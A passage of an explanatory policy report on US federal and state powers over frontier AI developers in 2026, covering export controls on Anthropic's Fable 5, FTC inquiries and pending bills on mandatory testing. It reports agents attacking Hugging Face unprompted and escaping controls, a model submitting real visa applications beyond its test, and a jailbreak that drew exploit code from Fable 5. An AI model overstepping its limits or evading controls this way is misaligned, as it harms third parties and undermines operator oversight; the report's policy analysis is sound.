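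Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that Clayton's and Michael's appointments framed model safety as a national security matter requiring discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His concern fits the secrecy around Order 14409, though consumer protection is one of the main duties of Ferguson's agency.

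### The incident guidance of October 16

The center's clearest response to the summer's events came on October 16, when it joined the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test highly capable agents. Members of a task group in NIST's consortium commented on the document, according to The Vanguard USA.

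It defines a "control incident" as a case in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and thereby compromise the limits or oversight their operator set. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a hijacking like the center's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent would not, because an attacker directs the agent.

The guidance is voluntary, but it points to several channels for reporting:

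- Companies should meet any legal duty they already have, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA.
- They should voluntarily send details specific to AI to the center and to the NSA's security center. This includes near misses, in which the agent did not get past every control.
- They should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

If a training agent reached a hospital's network next month, the developer would know which two offices to notify, guidance that companies lacked in July. But the guidance does not require developers to notify either office, and they would still decide for themselves whether a public account was appropriate. The company with the most to hide could therefore stay silent, even if the center learned a lot from others that reported near misses.

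### Informal reports to the White House

On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article does not name the office. Its headline describes the center as already reporting to the White House, which goes further than the text. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

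Critics feared that politics could influence decisions on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. For example, a tester might find a serious weakness in a model days before its developer's chief executive was due at the White House. An official who saw the draft first could ask for a milder summary, and the public could not compare that summary with the original draft.

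Others thought closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this view some support. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on their abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. A center with direct access to the White House might have had more influence.

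Funding is less certain because Congress sets the center's regular budget. The White House could request more money and help win votes for it, but it can't appropriate the money.

The White House also had plenty of influence over the center before November. It had removed Burns, and administration officials had told the center to stop publishing. The arrangement would therefore add less to that influence than the critics' warnings suggest, and it might give staff more chance to explain their results. The greater risk comes from combining the arrangement with the publication halt. When the center published detailed scores and methods, outsiders could look for signs that someone had softened a conclusion.

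Some members of Congress now wanted a different agency to review AI models. A bill introduced on November 10 would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### American models in British reports

System cards are another place where the public might learn what the center had found, because developers decide their contents and the June halt did not apply to them. The cards from summer 2026 contained little from the center. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none that the center had.

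This doesn't show that the center found nothing. Companies may have left out its results because they were classified or overlapped with British ones. The center may also have tested for hacking ability while UK AISI looked for holes in the safeguards, work that more naturally produces a list of weaknesses. The center's June test of the Anthropic model shows that it could examine a model without anything from the test appearing in the list. The test's length and findings do not appear to be public.

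On December 1, UK AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive research. UK AISI had spent five months building the simulation to be its hardest test. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

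The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that usually block such attacks. UK AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

The center does not appear to have published an assessment of either Astra model. The need to keep developers' goodwill can't fully explain its silence, because UK AISI also depends on developers for early access and still published this worrying result about a leading American company's models.

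## Federal powers that can bind a frontier AI developer

The center can test a model only if the developer consents, but other federal agencies have legal power over the same companies. Congress created most of these powers for other purposes, such as directing war production, restricting trade with hostile states and preventing false advertising. They matter here if officials could use them to examine a model before release, stop or delay its release, or punish a company for a false claim about safety.

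### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's lapsed reporting duty, lets the president demand reports and sworn testimony. He can also inspect records, premises and property if needed to administer the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The government might argue that an unreleased model is property it can inspect, but no administration appears to have tried this. The January 2024 survey only asked for information, and the Commerce Department would not say which companies had to answer it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024).

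Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other work. Officials could more easily use this power to obtain a model than to keep one off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Act to make the company drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* identifies these as limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have carried out the threat.

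The Act doesn't govern what companies tell the public about safety. A separate criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, punishes anyone who knowingly tells federal officials a material lie, even in a voluntary test. An employee who deliberately gave the center's staff false test results could therefore be prosecuted. But a company that declined to share its results would probably not violate the statute, unless some other rule required it to disclose them.

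Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it every few years, so the government could conduct a new survey only while section 705 is in force.

### Export controls and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

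The department used these powers against Anthropic in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners to use in defending computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

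The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, although its letter did not mention American users. The controls lasted 18 days, until June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

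It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

#### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had recently learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

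David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He called the result of the jailbreak a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit code.

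If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government doesn't appear to have published one of its own. Anthropic also wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is only the company's paraphrase, but it makes the center's own findings a less likely reason for the ban.

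Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. On June 26 the department allowed listed organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the remaining controls, and Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

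#### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in specified countries, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

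The harder problem is that someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not "release" it. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original source code from it. By analogy, using a model should not count as receiving the technology inside it. The department could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing.

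Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. That is a reasonable argument for controlling some answers about hacking, but it hardly justifies blocking unrelated uses, such as a French accountant asking Fable about a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thought a blanket ban would require showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

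Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the directive on June 23. No ruling on the merits appears to be public. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger must rely on narrower grounds, such as the Constitution or a claim that the department exceeded its powers.

Export controls come closest to a federal power to stop a release. Lutnick sent his letter after the launch, but he could have sent it a day before. However, a developer that could verify its customers' nationality could still serve Americans. Export controls also don't entitle officials to examine a model, though officials can make access a condition of lifting the controls.

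### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. For example, a company might advertise that no tester had ever broken its biology safeguards, despite having a report of a successful attack. The FTC could act on that claim much more easily than on a vague boast such as "our safest model yet".

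On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. These demands can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them if a company refuses.

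The FTC's October demands sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relied on Axios. The agency reportedly also planned to question the companies' top executives. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* is probably mistaken in reporting that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. The FTC's demands cover testimony to its own investigators, and Congress has its own subpoena power.

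Section 6(b) of the same Act also lets the FTC order companies to provide information for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, giving them 45 days to respond. According to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), that study was about business partnerships and competition, while the new inquiry concerns consumer risks. As of October 1, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

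The FTC might obtain a company's internal tests of an unreleased model if they were relevant to its inquiry. Those tests would not be independent, and a demand for the model itself would be harder to justify. The agency can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, but it does not appear to have used this power to try to block a frontier model's release.

The penalties for a first false claim can be mild. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) states that investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the FTC usually has to show that the company violated an earlier order or a specific rule. A first case often ends with an order to stop making the claim, with fines if the company disobeys.

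Securities law may add pressure. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, and a company that misleads investors about a serious safety problem can face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from shareholders.

### What the government can demand as a customer

The government can require safety tests, early access or written guarantees as a condition of buying an AI system. Under the False Claims Act, a company that deliberately makes a false statement to win federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An agency could therefore require by contract that the center test every major update, and a supplier that lied about those tests would take a large financial risk. The 2025 Action Plan set no such condition for federal purchases in general.

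The government's best-known use of its buying power against a frontier developer concerned military use, not testing. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon can exclude such a supplier from certain contracts. Anthropic argued in a later statement that the designation could not stop military contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Rozenshtein called the designation "legally dubious", and the company was still fighting it in court in June.

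The National Security Agency kept working with Anthropic after the designation, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Losing federal contracts can be costly, but it doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model to the public.

### Computer crime and the October reporting mandate

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into other people's computers. It applies much more clearly to an employee who tells an agent to attack a hospital than to the summer's incidents, because the main offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a company that knew its agents were escaping and let them continue.

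On November 5, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The founding memorandum mentions corporations engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, as well as foreign states and criminal groups, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). There appears to be no public federal charge against a frontier developer over a break-in by an AI agent.

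Federal law on reporting cyber incidents is also a poor fit. Once its final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organizations to report serious incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours. But the duty falls on the organization that experiences the incident. If OpenAI's agents broke into a power company, the power company might have to report the attack, but OpenAI might not, because its own systems would still be working normally.

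The White House seemed to close this gap in October, after Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy didn't load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

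On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told Axios that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

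The announcement did not create an enforceable duty, as far as the public record shows. The Force gave its statement exclusively to Axios and named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. No formal order, or legal basis for one, appears to be public. The Force cannot impose such a duty itself, so an agency with that power would have to act, perhaps by sending another survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

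The administration's next steps also suggest that the duty did not yet exist. In mid-October the Force put Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge of designing a reporting process. The guidance that the center and two security agencies published on October 16 was voluntary. A day later the Force's leader, Jay Clayton, spoke of mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

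In November the Force reportedly urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that reported critical incidents. The source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's news page, so the details need confirmation. Protecting companies that report makes sense if the government still relies on them to do so voluntarily, though some mandatory reporting schemes offer similar protection.

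### How a voluntary request becomes hard to refuse

Officials can influence a release without using these powers directly. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

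OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but its executives told WIRED that they couldn't explain how officials chose which companies to approve (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies were approved. The center then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

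In early July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the wider release. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official was right about the law, since Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement and no other order appears to have bound OpenAI. But Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and OpenAI had waited to release it more widely.

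The timing helps explain why a company might wait. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model for two weeks, just after the Commerce Department took a competitor's best model off the market with a letter that arrived on a Friday evening. The developer has every right to refuse, but if it then received a similar letter, a lawsuit might succeed only after months. A two-week delay would be far less disruptive and would keep officials friendly. Nobody has to make a threat, and a developer that complies with a request has no formal order to challenge in court.

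Fear was probably not OpenAI's only reason. Axios' source said the company had started working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI may also have agreed that a model with strong hacking abilities needed more testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", which suggests reluctance but doesn't prove coercion.

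The Anthropic case shows more clearly how a promise can become hard to break. In a June 30 post, the company committed to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. In its letter lifting the export controls, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider them if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Public descriptions don't establish that these are the same commitments. If they overlap, Anthropic would risk another export restriction by refusing to give CAISI a model, even though its testing agreement remained voluntary.

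Informal pressure can get results within days, which is useful when a model is dangerous, but it also makes it easy for officials to treat companies differently. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

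### What three states require

State laws impose clearer duties on developers, though they rely mostly on disclosure. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In the report, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

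SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A California prosecutor could therefore seek a fine for a first false claim, which the FTC usually can't do. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so it might not cover an agent that files unwanted visa applications but injures nobody.

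New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds regular independent audits of developers' safety practices, starting in 2028.

None of the three laws appears to require a developer to give government testers an unreleased model or wait for approval before releasing it. The laws would make hiding a problem riskier, but a developer could still disclose a serious weakness and release the model on schedule.

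| Law | Access before release | Stop or delay a release | Punish a false safety claim | Known use against a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Information, yes; the model itself, untested | Doubtful | Only lies to officials, under a separate statute | Survey in 2024; reported threat to Anthropic in 2026 |
| Export Control Reform Act | Only as a condition of a licence or of lifting controls | Yes, but the legal basis is disputed | Only lies to officials | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
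| FTC Act | Documents and testimony relevant to an inquiry | Only through a court, and untested | Yes, though fines for a first offence are limited | Orders in 2024; demands in October 2026 |
| Procurement law | As a condition of sale | No, apart from sales to the government | Yes, if the lie was meant to win federal money | Anthropic's supply chain designation, 2026 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No | No | No | No public charge |
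| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | No | No | No general power | None known |
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Published reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | No | Yes in California | California's duties in force since January 2026 |

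## Bills in Congress and the dispute over mandatory testing

Members of Congress from both parties have tried since 2024 to set by law what the center may demand from developers. By early December 2026, none of their bills had become law, and testing still depended on developers' consent. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

### The bills of 2024

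During Biden's presidency, two bills would have established the institute in law. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would also have renamed the institute (DLA Piper, 2024). Committees in both chambers approved them. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Center for AI Policy among the House bill's supporters. The institute was easy to support because its testing was voluntary and it imposed no duties on companies.

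The Senate bill ordered "the Director" to set up the institute without specifying which director. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) noted that this presumably meant the director of NIST, although another section used the same word for the director of the National Science Foundation.

In October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to act before the session ended (ITI and ARI, 2024). SIIA, a software industry association, wanted a federal body to serve as a primary liaison with the private sector (SIIA, 2024). Neither bill passed before that Congress ended, 17 days before Trump took office, so Lutnick could later change the institute's name and mission with a press release.

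### Five later proposals

Some members of Congress have since proposed writing the center and its voluntary testing into law. Others have proposed requiring testing before release, or setting federal safety rules for developers that would override state rules.

| Proposal | Responsible agency | Trigger | Duty on developers | Penalty | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), 2026 | The center, within NIST | A developer chooses to sign an agreement | None | None | Stay in force, but states can't regulate a company with information it gave the center |
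| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal), 2025 | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Join a testing programme and hand over code, data or weights on request | At least $1 million a day | Not mentioned |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer–Lawler), 2026 | Commerce writes the rules, the NSA tests | "Covered" models, before release and after major changes | Give the NSA access and generally follow its recommendations | Not reported | Not reported |
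| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | The center licenses private auditors | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, undergo audits twice a year, report incidents | Civil penalties | Three-year bar on laws about how developers build models |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish reports, report incidents and, for bigger companies, undergo audits | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bar on overlapping safety laws |

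### Writing the voluntary center into law

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would keep the center in NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text that the House Science Committee took up in June 2026 (*AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) provides for voluntary testing agreements and gives the center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

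The bill would fix some of the problems of the past two years. The Commerce Department would have three months to appoint a director, who would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy. Such a seat would have given the center a strong claim to help design the classified benchmark under Order 14409. But the director "may" publish assessments and doesn't have to, so officials could still push to keep them unpublished, as they reportedly did in June.

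The confidentiality clause goes further than anything NIST has disclosed about the existing agreements. The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company gave it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. If Anthropic gave the center a design document showing that one of Anthropic's filters didn't work as described in its published safety framework, California could not use the document to enforce its own law. It is less clear whether the clause would also protect the center's test results, since the center produces them itself using a model the company supplies.

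The committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress had appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 on experts the center could hire outside the usual civil service rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that would endanger the bill. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress could still appropriate less.

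Young and Cantwell reintroduced their Senate bill in February 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026), the bill would authorize the center to promote voluntary standards and would create places to test AI with the national laboratories. Neither bill appears to have reached a floor vote.

In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* had proposed something much larger, a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, after $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could send warnings straight to the National Security Council. The proposal would have the White House study whether existing law was enough and then tell Congress if the center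 needed subpoena power or a right of access to models, rather than asking for compulsory powers outright.

Much of the setup money would go toward a secure computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, and a government computer that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The federation thought 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, but that the center could not hold weights safely without sufficient security. This is a practical objection to any bill that lets officials demand weights before they can store them securely.

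### Making tests a condition of release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme with classified tests and expert attackers. No developer could release a model above the threshold, even as a free download, without taking part. A year of fines at the minimum rate would cost a company with $5 billion in annual revenue about 7% of that revenue.

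The bill would require developers to participate in testing but sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill doesn't let officials forbid a release because of those findings. A developer that had joined the programme and handed over everything could lawfully launch a model that the testers considered dangerous. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't define "participate", so a developer could not be sure whether it had to wait for the results.

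The programme would last seven years. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days. The programme would also develop options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill had gone no further than its referral to committee.

A November 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the testers more power. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That rule would protect companies from the open-ended wait that Chilson feared under Order 14409,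 but it would also let a dangerous model through if the NSA fell behind. The reviews would be broader than the order's, covering help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

Neither bill makes the center responsible for testing. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST, the center's parent agency, lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

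### A federal standard in place of state laws

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed Order 14409. It would have changed the center more than any other proposal. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director would license "independent verification organizations", private auditors that large developers would have to hire. The director could also order extra audits, and would receive the audit reports and reports of critical safety incidents. DLA Piper's account mentions no power for the center to demand a model for its own tests or to stop a release. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

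The draft met opposition within hours. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group that Gottheimer co-chairs, said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Industry, labour and civil society groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still considered the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

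The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills because up to eight House committees would have had to handle the whole draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety provisions in November and a vote on a recombined package in December. No such vote appears to have been held by the start of December.

Those safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the center's role. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license auditors and handle incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier to assess their risk controls continuously.

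Unlike the draft, as DLA Piper describes it, the FRONTIER Act includes a way to stop a release. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. This process would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An administration that wanted to repeat the action against Fable 5 would therefore need a different ground, such as use by a foreign military. Lieu's separate AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, with fines of up to $20 million a day for noncompliance, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

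*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, criticizes how little the act provides for the new under secretary and notes that this official could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms the second point. If a developer found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

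### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies tell a partner more than they would tell a regulator. The best evidence is Anthropic's work with the center in 2025, when the company shared unprotected models, design documents and its classifiers' scores. A company that expected a fine might have had lawyers review each document first. H.R. 9363 follows this reasoning by banning the use of shared information against the company that supplied it.

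It is hard to tell from the record whether the companies cooperated out of trust or under pressure. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements while the White House was considering formal vetting of new models. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access on the day the Commerce Department lifted its export controls.

The immaturity of the science is a better argument, though mainly against pass marks. Suppose a law had banned any model that solved more than 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of 40, so it would have been banned. With three fewer it would have passed, and it solved one of the 18 only once in ten attempts. On another benchmark, the same version of Sonnet scored far lower after the institute changed the test settings. A developer whose product depended on scores like these would have good grounds to sue.

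None of this counts much against compulsory access. The testers who took over ChatGPT Agent's computer didn't need a precise score to show OpenAI that it had a problem, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't set a pass mark. The FRONTIER Act would depend more on the science, because its verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. They might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that someone uses the model to poison a reservoir, and there is no accepted method for estimating either.

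An office on the scale of CAISI+ could plausibly handle mandatory testing, because there are few frontier models. At the release rate Chilson counted, even Gottheimer's maximum of 60 days would mean only about four models under test at a time, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on its small budget. A small agency cannot license an industry on $10 million a year, but Congress could raise its budget. Skilled testers would still be hard to hire on government pay.

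Delays keep models from people who would use them well. Programmers with no interest in hacking lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days because of the controls on it. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If so, a 60-day delay could use up between a quarter and a half of the time defenders have with a new closed model before attackers can download a similar open-weight one.

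Developers can run their own tests during a government review, so the review need not add its full length to the schedule. Industry leaders have also become less insistent on speed. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

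### The case for compulsion

The most obvious objection to voluntary access is that a company can withdraw it. No company is publicly known to have left its agreement with the center, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed theirs under an administration with different aims. In the nearest case, Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, but this is unconfirmed. Still, nothing publicly known obliges any of the five companies to offer its next model.

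The complaint that companies choose the terms and timing of testing has much more support. The o1 testers had limited time and a faulty early version of the model, and NIST still mentioned no minimum testing period when it announced the 2026 agreements. A statute could set a minimum period and require developers to supply the version they intend to release.

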